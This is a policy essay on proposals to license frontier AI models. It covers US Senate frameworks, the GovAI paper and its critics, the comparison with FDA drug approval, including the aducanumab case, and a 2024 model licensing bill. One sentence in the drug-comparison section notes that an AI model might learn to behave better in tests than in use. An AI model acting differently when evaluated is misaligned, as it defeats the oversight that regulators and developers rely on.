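In September 2023 Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published an outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies that develop sophisticated models, or whose models serve high-risk purposes, would have to register with the body, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI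 Framework* (2023). The body could also audit companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, and people harmed by AI could sue.

The outline referred to both registration and licensing, but its supporters read it as licensing. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, an organisation that campaigned for AI safety laws, describes companies applying for permission and endorses the idea wholeheartedly. In a statement quoted in The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*, Daniel Colson, the director of another policy institute, named licensing for training and deployment among the most important policy objectives for safety advocates.

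The senators gave GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model and already on sale, as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman and the GovAI paper had both said that existing models did not call for licensing, so the senators' framework went further than either.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Congress did not enact the framework. The two senators returned to the idea in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep an advanced model off the market until it met specified safety criteria.

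### Five questions for the paper and the framework

| Question | GovAI | Blumenthal and Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | A process that includes, at a minimum, AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives | Congress sets broad duties such as risk management; open who turns them into tests |
| Who tests the model? | The developer, then outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), some perhaps from government | The developer, subject to audits by the oversight body |
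| Who decides? | A government authority; open which one | The independent oversight body |
| Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal? | Open | Open |
| Who selects and pays the experts? | Open, apart from advice on avoiding capture | Open, apart from conflict-of-interest rules for staff |

The most serious gap in both proposals is the lack of an appeal. The GovAI paper acknowledges the problem. It discusses where the regulatory authority should sit and what checks and balances it would need, and warns that the power to constrain frontier models could serve narrow political interests or corrupt governments, but it leaves the solutions to later work. The gap matters more because the senators want the agency to be "independent". An agency that the president cannot easily direct is harder to misuse for political ends but also harder for voters to correct. Unless a court or tribunal could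 review the substance of a refusal, the agency's technical staff would make the final decision.

The paper gives safety experts a formal role in setting standards, as one group among several. It also expects developers to pilot the practices that later become the standards, so the companies would have a large say in the first draft. In the most dangerous cases, it recommends that developers consult independent safety experts closely before experimenting further with a model. The experts' roles are advisory, but the shortage of expertise in government, which the paper treats as a serious problem, would make them stronger.

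The paper asks for evaluations that depend as little as possible on the evaluator's judgement, but it also says that drawing out a model's capabilities is often an "art" and that the work requires creativity. As long as that is true, nobody can write a standard exact enough to remove testers' discretion.

The director of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had told Congress that it might need a new agency to license AI software. CSET pointed out that a government cannot properly license AI developers until it has defined the key elements of what it is licensing. Neither the paper nor the framework had done so. The paper admits that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulation. It suggests that an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but warns that the regulator might lengthen the list over time and overburden developers.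 It therefore proposes that the legislature specify the factors the regulator must consider, which would also limit the experts' power.

### Power for whoever holds the full model

In 2023, a year before Ngo claimed that safety people would become the arbiters, the programmer and educator Jeremy Howard had a different fear. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) answered the GovAI paper within days. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safe models would therefore end up keeping the public away from the models themselves and allowing access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The staff of a few companies would still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service. They could study and modify it, and use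 it to build the next one faster than anybody outside could.

Howard expected this imbalance to be unstable. Anyone who wanted to compete would try to steal a model, spend around $100 million training one, or get a job with access to the models or to the decisions about them. Stopping people from pooling their home computers to train a model would require surveillance of personal machines. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote the GovAI paper and had written elsewhere that policing personal computers in that way would be ethically unacceptable.

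He also said that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. The title page confirms direct ties to AI developers. Eight of the 24 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and Shavit did his part as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and policy institutes, and according to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Such ties are a good reason to check whether the proposed rules favour large developers, but they are not evidence that the rules do. The paper also acknowledges comments from Howard, Ngo and Helen Toner, who later criticised the licensing push.

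Howard's argument depends on what would happen without licensing. A company that keeps its model's weights private already has the advantage he describes, and no law obliges it to share them. Licensing makes the imbalance worse only if it stops someone from training or openly releasing a model that would have caught up. That was a realistic fear in 2023, when open models were improving quickly, but it concerns open release more than licensing in general. A regime that licensed only the few largest developers and let everyone else release their models freely would avoid much of the problem.

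He also argues that an "undemocratic licensing board" would have the final say over who may build the world's most powerful technology, and could become the world's most powerful group. This fits awkwardly with his first fear, since a board that can refuse a company permission threatens that company's dominance. Howard connects the two fears through regulatory capture. He does not explore what would happen if the board resisted capture. Its members and their advisers, many of whom might be safety experts, would then hold the power he describes.

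The GovAI paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had already addressed several of these charges. It says that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and proposes that governments watch for abuses of market dominance, support wide access to low-risk AI and subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs. It describes regulation as a way to move power from private companies to governments that answer to the public. It also cites two polls in which 52 per cent and 70 per cent of Americans favoured a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance. But public support would not make a licensing board accountable, and the paper devotes only a few sentences to remedies for market dominance.

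### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licensing would work. Their 2023 post on AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats licensing as a form of non-proliferation, like the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Malicious developers would not apply for licences. To catch them, a government would have to make data centres report their biggest customers, and the reporting would have to cover smaller and smaller customers as training got cheaper. They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, at under $1 million, using fewer than 400 chips.

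These figures show that any given capability becomes cheap, but not that the frontier does, since developers tend to spend the savings on larger models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but say it would gain a few years at most. How serious that objection is depends on how people use the time. Defenders who need two years to fix vulnerable software would find that time valuable. On the other side of the debate, the GovAI authors conceded that if millions of people became able to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to protect against dangerous uses.

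Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection is concentration. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, one flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant the model rates poorly may be turned down everywhere. A few companies would also influence what people can say to a chatbot and what the chatbot persuades them of. At the May hearing, Altman had told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in this but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus said he feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy".

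The last item on Narayanan and Kapoor's list bears most directly on experts. They regard lobbying for licensing as itself a form of regulatory capture, and predict that if it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss critics as outsiders with no expertise in AI's capabilities and risks. Licensing would then affect who counts as an expert. If a regulator accepts only people who have worked with the most advanced models, most of its experts will be company employees or evaluators to whom the companies gave access. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and evaluate leading models.

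Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* puts licences to build or distribute powerful AI in the same category as export controls and bans on open models. They still argue that such measures are hard to enforce and concentrate AI in a few hands, but they now put more weight on the fragility of a society that relies on keeping dangerous AI scarce, because it has few defences left when the restrictions fail. They recommend investing instead in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from misuse. The GovAI authors also wanted such protections, such as screening by companies that synthesise DNA, but in addition to regulating the models. The two sides differ mainly over how long restrictions would work and how much they would reduce competition in the meantime.

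### Baptists, bootleggers and fellows

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, described the motives of people calling for AI regulation with a comparison borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American restrictions on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they sold alcohol illegally. To Andreessen, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear it, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He warned that the bootleggers tend to win. He also claimed that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay AI safety experts to be alarmed.

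The charge against the executives is plausible in general, but the record is mixed. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which addresses the concern about personal financial gain but leaves open whether he sought an advantage for his company. IBM was as well placed as any company to benefit from licensing, yet it argued against a new agency. Two years later Altman changed his mind. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he told senators it would be "disastrous" if the government had to approve models in advance, and Fortune (2025) contrasts this with the agency he had proposed in 2023. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes a notable shift among several industry leaders at the same hearing.

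If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep rivals out, it would probably have continued to ask for licensing as those rivals got stronger. The change could also mean that the company asked for licensing when it was popular and unlikely to happen soon, and dropped it once it lost political support. Either way, Altman's support in 2023 is poor evidence of what a licensing regime would have done for OpenAI.

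Andreessen's remark about paid experts is closer to Ngo's claim, but it relies on the motive that Ngo deliberately left out. Nearly every expert is paid, and by the same test Andreessen's investments would discredit his essay. A better version of the complaint is that a licensing regime would create steady demand for people who can evaluate dangerous models, so organisations that offer evaluations have an interest in the regime even if all their staff are sincere. Legislators can address this without judging anyone's motives, by barring anyone who lobbies for a mandatory test from supplying it.

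In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon documented that Open Philanthropy, the large funder of AI safety work, financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He also described financial and personal ties between the funder and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. From this he inferred that a network was steering Washington towards fears of catastrophe and away from harms that AI was already causing, to the benefit of those developers. The article cited an outside researcher's worry that experts with such funding would push for a licensing regime that locked in the leading companies.

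The placements and payments are facts, but the steering is harder to establish because it requires showing that an office took a position it would not otherwise have taken. Fellows work for the offices that host them, and those offices can ignore their advice. Blumenthal and Hawley had also heard Altman and Marcus argue publicly for licensing four months before publishing their framework. Still, a legislator with little technical staff may rely heavily on the one person in the office who knows the subject, and in 2023 that person's salary might have come from a foundation with firm views on AI risk.

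The GovAI paper favoured something similar. It identified a lack of expertise as the main route to capture by industry, so it called TechCongress, a programme that places technologists with members of Congress, promising but unlikely to be enough. It also suggested rotating officials between roles, involving many interest groups in rule-making, and making regulators wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. These precautions mostly guard against influence from companies. The waiting period would not affect an official who came from a safety organisation and went back to one, or a fellow whose salary came from a foundation. Drafters who took Bordelon's evidence seriously would need to extend the rules to funders and advocacy groups.

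### Toner's verdict

In May 2025, Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, published *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* on her site, *Rising Tide*. The magazine AI Frontiers also ran the piece, as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. Toner describes the licensing push as short-lived. She agrees that the GovAI paper offered licensing as only one item on a menu, but says that the AI policy community worried about existential risks treated licensing as a go-to recommendation for months.

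Her criticism uses a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, with stasis, which values control and makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions. Toner puts the licensing push on the side of stasis, along with the common assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, though she does not think AI safety inherently belongs there. She credits Howard with taking AI's potential power seriously while arguing that centralised power is the greater danger.

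She also reports that in August 2023 she helped run two workshops on how a licensing regime or something like it could work. The participants concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time, which did not surprise her. Some of the people best placed to design a licensing regime had therefore reached this conclusion a month before Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one in their framework.

Toner still thinks that misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control, could end any dynamic future, and that preventing this is a necessary first step. But she does not think a society would have succeeded if it prevented this by massively concentrating power. She favours transparency, whistleblower protections and a market of outside auditors, and admits that she has no full solution. She also values open models, but wants some precautionary friction before a developer openly releases a frontier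 model.

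## The comparison with drug approval

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Gary Marcus had the FDA in mind when he told the Senate in 2023 how AI should be regulated, and several later proposals for licensing copied the idea. Opponents of licensing use the comparison too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has claimed that the 2026 US arrangement is worse than an FDA for AI.

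Most people who draw the comparison leave it vague. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions drug approval needs to work and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They take no view on whether drug approval is good policy. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote *Reputation and Power*, a long history of the FDA.

### A veto joined to a test

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of mandatory testing and a veto. A firm must test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The US executive order of 2023 didn't qualify, because it obliged some AI developers to report test results but gave officials no power to approve or refuse a release.

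The veto gives the regulator control over the testing. A drug company needs the FDA's consent, so it chooses and runs its trials to meet the agency's requirements. It needs the agency's permission even to start testing on people. Early trials check for basic toxicity, later ones check whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, and the agency sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. By the time the company applies to sell the drug, the agency has already influenced most of the evidence. Most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments rather than the final decision.

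Regulators usually demand more evidence than a company would want for its own purposes, so companies do more testing. A company also has other drugs in development, and the newest drugs tend to earn the most, partly because of patents. Even a profitable company therefore wants to stay on good terms with the agency, since a good reputation can make the next approval more likely and faster.

In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter called the power that comes from the veto "gate-keeping" power, and distinguished it from the power to give companies orders, for example about manufacturing. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that few federal agencies have gatekeeping power. A company that expects a refusal may abandon a drug without applying, so a count of refusals would understate this power.

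Carpenter also describes a "conceptual" power, which is the ability to shape how people think about developing drugs. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, learninghealthadam, a blogger who has worked at the FDA, considers this the book's central insight. Some of the concepts came from outside the agency. Carpenter and Ezell say that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, were critical to the FDA's idea of testing drugs in phases. Those researchers had no formal authority over the approval of other people's drugs, yet companies still follow a sequence they helped design. AI safety researchers could gain similar influence over an AI regulator without working for it, if it adopted their tests.

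### Where frontier AI fits badly

The pills that patients take contain the same molecule that the company tested, but an AI model can change after testing. A developer or customer can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples, or connect it to software that lets it use tools. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so Carpenter and Ezell face the question that Guha and colleagues raise about which updates a rule should cover. Such changes also make evidence harder to accumulate. Regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports about one version of a model may be of little use in judging another.

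A failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of misuse, but an unreleased AI model is easier to steal and misuse. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore consider requiring approval for training runs and data centres as well. It is also unclear who should apply, because the company that offers a model to the public may not have built it, and may choose its own safeguards without the access or staff to test the model properly.

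Testing may be the hardest problem. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and regulators know how to measure the damage and estimate its probability from a large trial. Carpenter and Ezell found no such established indicators for catastrophic risks from AI. Sometimes people can list the possible disasters but cannot assign them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and sometimes they cannot even complete the list. Red-teamers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also learn during training to behave better in tests than it does in use.

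Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator should not adopt the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine the end of the world. That is sensible, but it leaves open how likely a disaster has to be before a regulator acts. A drug official can weigh a measured probability of liver damage against the benefit to patients. An AI official without such a figure would have to rely on experts to judge how likely the harm was, which would give them more influence over AI licences than they have over most drug approvals.

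Enforcement is the other large obstacle. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the follow-up studies they commit to. Five years after it approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and had submitted another eight for review.

Carpenter and Ezell share Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that cheaper training would help developers escape notice, and add that laboratories could move to countries with laxer rules. Because harm from an AI model could spread across borders, they think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

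### How the FDA got its veto

Even so, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out that approval could work for AI. The FDA did not have a veto over drugs at first. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies did not need approval before selling them. Federal law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Both changes followed particular crises and depended on progress in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials.

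AI regulation might develop in the same way. Officials would learn from registration and reporting rules which definitions work and which dangers they can measure, and they could gain a veto once the tests were good enough. Carpenter and Ezell also use drug regulation to question the fear that countries will compete to be lenient. Europe long demanded less evidence than the United States but then moved towards American standards, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

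They admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness because the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. A country that waits for a crisis before it gives a regulator the veto is betting that the first crisis will be moderate. They do not solve this problem, and it is the main reason someone who accepts the rest of their paper might still want licensing early.

They concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI might not exist yet, but that policy and research could create them. They did not argue for immediate licensing. Open Philanthropy supported the work. Politico had described the funder's influence in Washington the year before.

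### Who decides and who only votes

Carpenter and Ezell write mostly about "the regulator" as a single decision-maker. Inside the FDA, staff scientists review a company's data and senior officials make the decision. On difficult cases the agency can consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside specialists that may include representatives of patients, consumers and industry. Committees meet in public and usually vote.

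The committees' votes are not binding. The federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the FDA commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee considers. A related rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lets the commissioner judge whether a hearing would be in the public interest. The outside experts therefore have no formal power to arbitrate, and usually cannot insist on being consulted.

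In practice the agency mostly does what its advisory committees recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined the 409 meetings that committees on human drugs held from 2010 to 2021. The agency acted in line with 262 (88 per cent) of the 298 votes that they could compare with a later decision. Earlier studies that they cite found that the agency disagreed with its committees in 22 per cent of cases from 2008 to 2015 and in 28 per cent of new drug decisions from 1997 to 2006.

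The agency followed favourable votes more often than unfavourable ones. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. But a year after an unfavourable vote, it had still not approved 58 of 66 drugs, and new evidence may explain many of the later approvals. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

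High agreement is weak evidence of influence, for the same reason as with the imaginary evaluator Kestrel. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for it: the committees persuade the agency, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency organises them to get the answer it wants. The agency also chooses which cases the committees see. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this pattern as a sign that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal.

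### Aducanumab

The case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, shows what happens when the advisers and the agency disagree. The drug clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with the disease. In one of Biogen's two large trials, Study 302, patients who took the drug declined more slowly, but the other, Study 301, did not meet its main goal. On 6 November 2020 an FDA committee voted on four questions, which are shortened here. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) records them in full.

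| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, an early-stage trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the disease process in the brain? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

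The agency's own experts were also divided. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the internal statistical review as critical and the neurological one as glowing, and BioPharma Dive reported that an FDA reviewer had called Study 302 "exceptionally persuasive". The dispute was therefore among experts, rather than between scientists on the committee and bureaucrats at the agency. Officials had to choose between opposite conclusions that experts had drawn from the same trials.

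On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company carries out another trial to confirm the benefit while the drug is on the market. Here the surrogate was the reduction in plaque. Dunn (2021), the head of the agency's neuroscience office, explained in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, that the conflicting trials had led officials to reconsider this route after the meeting. Cavazzoni, the head of the agency's drug centre, acknowledged in a public statement, *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, that the committee had never discussed accelerated approval.

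So the agency rejected the committee's answer, and its approval depended on whether less plaque would mean slower decline, which the committee had not voted on. The closest vote was the third, in which no member denied that the drug affected the disease process, but six of the 11 were unsure that the evidence was strong.

Three members resigned within days: the neurologists David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, and the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval* reports that the committee lost a third of its members from outside government. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He complained that the agency had switched criteria after the vote, and that some of its questions to the committee had seemed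 slanted towards approval. He also wrote that the agency's leaders had overruled both the committee and their own scientific staff when they approved eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, in 2016.

The officials had some good reasons to approve the drug. Alzheimer's patients had seen no new kind of treatment since 2003, and some of them celebrated the approval. How much uncertainty a dying person should be free to accept is a value judgement, and an accountable official is better suited to make it than a panel of neurologists. But accelerated approval also required a scientific finding that clearing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency needed the committee's expertise on that question, and could have reconvened the committee to get it.

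The confirmatory trial never settled the matter, because Biogen (2024) announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug. The company said the reason was a change in priorities, not concern about safety or effectiveness.

### Advisers an agency can do without

The committees' position has since become weaker. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend in disagreement, but the fall in meetings is clearer. In September 2025 the head of the agency's drug centre said he did not think committees were needed for individual drugs, though he later appeared to back away from this view. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept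 the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a meeting on four cancer applications.

On 30 April 2026 the FDA held its first advisory committee meeting on a drug in nine months, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. More meetings followed that summer. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that one committee voted 10 to 3 in favour of a melanoma treatment after FDA reviewers had called its main trial "not interpretable". Outside experts can be more lenient than agency staff as well as stricter.

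The same article shows how much can depend on who runs the agency. In February 2026 the FDA rejected a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. After the commissioner left in May, the new leaders decided that the existing clinical data were enough for the company to seek accelerated approval. If officials at a drug regulator with a century of experience can disagree this much about the same data, officials at an AI agency with newer tests would probably disagree more often. Staff can leave too, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering from a mass exodus the year before.

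### What carries over to AI

The veto's early influence should carry over to AI fairly well. A developer that needed permission for each major model would have a strong reason to use the regulator's preferred tests during training and to stay on good terms with those who run them. The FDA's division of labour could carry over too, since a legislature could still leave the decision to officials and give outside experts a public but non-binding vote. In light of aducanumab, it might also require officials to go back to the committee before deciding on new grounds.

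Tests for AI risks are less mature than tests for drugs. Aducanumab had gone through two large trials with an agreed measure of decline, and competent people still disagreed about the results. Most tests for catastrophic AI risks resemble the plaque measurement more than the trials. A test might show that a model answers hard questions about viruses, but officials want to know whether it would help someone start an epidemic, and nobody can run a trial of that. AI testers do have the advantage of being able to repeat a test on the same model within days and without risk to patients. Repetition makes the measurement more reliable, but it can't show that the measurement predicts the harm.

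The FDA can also draw on the whole medical profession. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts 1,315 participants in 88 meetings, although people who attended several meetings presumably count more than once. The median meeting had 15 members, and about half of all participants were temporary, which lets the agency bring in specialists for a particular disease. Independent experts on frontier models are almost certainly much scarcer, partly because developers control access to the models. An AI committee would struggle to exclude everyone who had a conflict of interest or had helped to write the tests. Its members would also have more leverage, because an agency that lost three of them in a week might not find replacements.

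The pace of AI development makes the largest difference to the experts' power. A drug approved 700 days after an unfavourable vote may still have years of sales ahead, but a model released two years late would no longer be at the frontier, so advice that would only delay a drug could in effect ban an AI model. Even the 74 days that typically followed a favourable vote would be a long wait for a developer that expects to replace the model within a year. The agency would be under pressure to skip the committee and rely on its own staff, as the FDA increasingly did even though drugs are developed far more slowly. Staff scientists and senior officials would then decide without a public vote to show whether outside experts agreed.

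## Two bills backed by safety organisations in 2024

Carpenter and Ezell thought in 2024 that approval regulation for frontier AI might have to wait for better tests. Some safety organisations did not want to wait. In April of that year the Center for AI Policy published a complete licensing statute for Congress to adopt. In California, the action fund of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill that would not have required a licence from anyone. (Californians call an outside group that helps to draft and promote a bill its sponsor.)

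Opponents attacked both bills as attempts to seize control of AI. That charge fits the Center for AI Policy's bill much better than it fits SB 1047, because the legislature removed the specialist agency from SB 1047 before passing it. Ngo thought SB 1047 had helped to unite libertarians with accelerationists.

### A permit for every step

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presents the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as model legislation, a draft that any legislator may use. No member of Congress had sponsored it at the time. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that the government must be ready to step in quickly in an emergency.

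In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2024) went through the bill section by section. He writes a newsletter on AI, takes the danger of catastrophe seriously and liked most of the bill, though he had objections. By his account, the bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers.

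| Tier | Initial definition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | 10²⁴ operations or more, and not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
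| Extremely high concern | The agency defines it within 12 months | The agency sets deployment requirements within 30 months |

The threshold between low and medium concern is a tenth of the European Union's and a hundredth of SB 1047's. Mowshowitz thought it too low. The definition of high concern matters more for the experts' power, because a model can fall under it just by being among the best. The bill's reason is that such models pose threats nobody fully understands yet. The developer of a leading model would therefore need permission even if every test had found no danger.

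A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, the possession of the model's weights and the deployment. A developer would have to apply again if it substantially changed its hardware, added features its training permit had not listed, or offered the finished model to a substantially different set of users. Mowshowitz could not tell what counts as a feature. He understood why someone would want all these permits, but noted that a company would have to keep applying for them in the ordinary course of business.

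Two provisions soften this. Existing systems are exempt, and specialised ones, such as weather forecasters, fraud detectors, self-driving cars and image generators, qualify for a fast track with a form shorter than two pages. Mowshowitz did not find image generators obviously harmless, and would have based the fast track on a system's capabilities rather than its developer's stated purpose for it.

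### Scores and judges

Under the bill, the agency would decide what earns a permit by writing a scoring rubric for each kind of permit and revising it at least once a year. The bill lists what officials should consider. An applicant for a training permit would specify the most capable system it intends to build, explain why that system would be safe, offer a theory predicting how its abilities will develop, and say what it will do if the prediction fails, including stopping. For deployment, officials would look for evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it reliably does what its developers intend. They would also weigh the danger that it could spread by itself, speed up AI research, or help with weapons and hacking.

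There is no agreed test for robust alignment. Most people who can say with any confidence whether the evidence for it is good enough come from AI safety research, where it is the central problem. A network security specialist from another part of government could judge the evidence on hacking, but not easily the evidence on alignment. So although the bill does not reserve the decision for safety experts, few other people are trained to make it.

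Officials would also score the applicant's record of forecasting what its models can do, and its resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz noted that a company could meet every written requirement and still be refused because officials did not trust it. He thought officials could use this to keep out newcomers, or someone the government disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. He wanted more hard requirements and less scoring by points, but he did not think fixed rules would solve the problem, because a determined company would get around them and rules strict enough to stop it would burden everyone else.

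The head of the agency would appoint human "AI Judges" to handle applications. Three of them, drawn at random, would decide each case within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators, and could attach conditions or ask for revisions. The random draw makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly judge and for the agency's head to choose a panel for a particular case, although the head still chooses the pool.

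A developer that lost could appeal to a standing board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal law gives the accused several chances on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is considered the worst error, whereas here the worst error is approving a dangerous model. He would have set a lower standard for approval and allowed fewer attempts. That makes sense if refusals are nearly always right, but appeals also protect against experts who are wrong or overreach. Neither *Frontier AI Regulation* nor the Blumenthal-Hawley framework had provided for appeals.

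Jules Robins, the only other person to answer Mowshowitz's public request for readers of the bill, pointed to a less usual provision that would give a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough. Robins regretted that confidentiality rules could hinder this official. He warmly supported the bill, but thought it relied heavily on top officials embracing its purpose and could lead to overreach.

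### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Individual permit decisions are easier to challenge in court than the rules behind them. Under the bill, a court could not weaken or set aside a rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter unless it had clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. This is a demanding standard of proof, and while tests for catastrophic risk remain as immature as Carpenter and Ezell describe, a developer could rarely prove that a looser rule was safe. The bill also requires the agency to review its thresholds for high concern every year and fix any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz noticed that it does not require the agency to relax thresholds that have become unnecessary.

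Congress would get annual reports and could still vote down the agency's rules, but the bill also limits that power. A major new federal rule normally takes effect only after 60 days, so that Congress can examine it, but the head of the agency could skip the wait to contain a major security risk. The law also normally stops an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule after Congress has rejected it. The bill would treat a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20 per cent.

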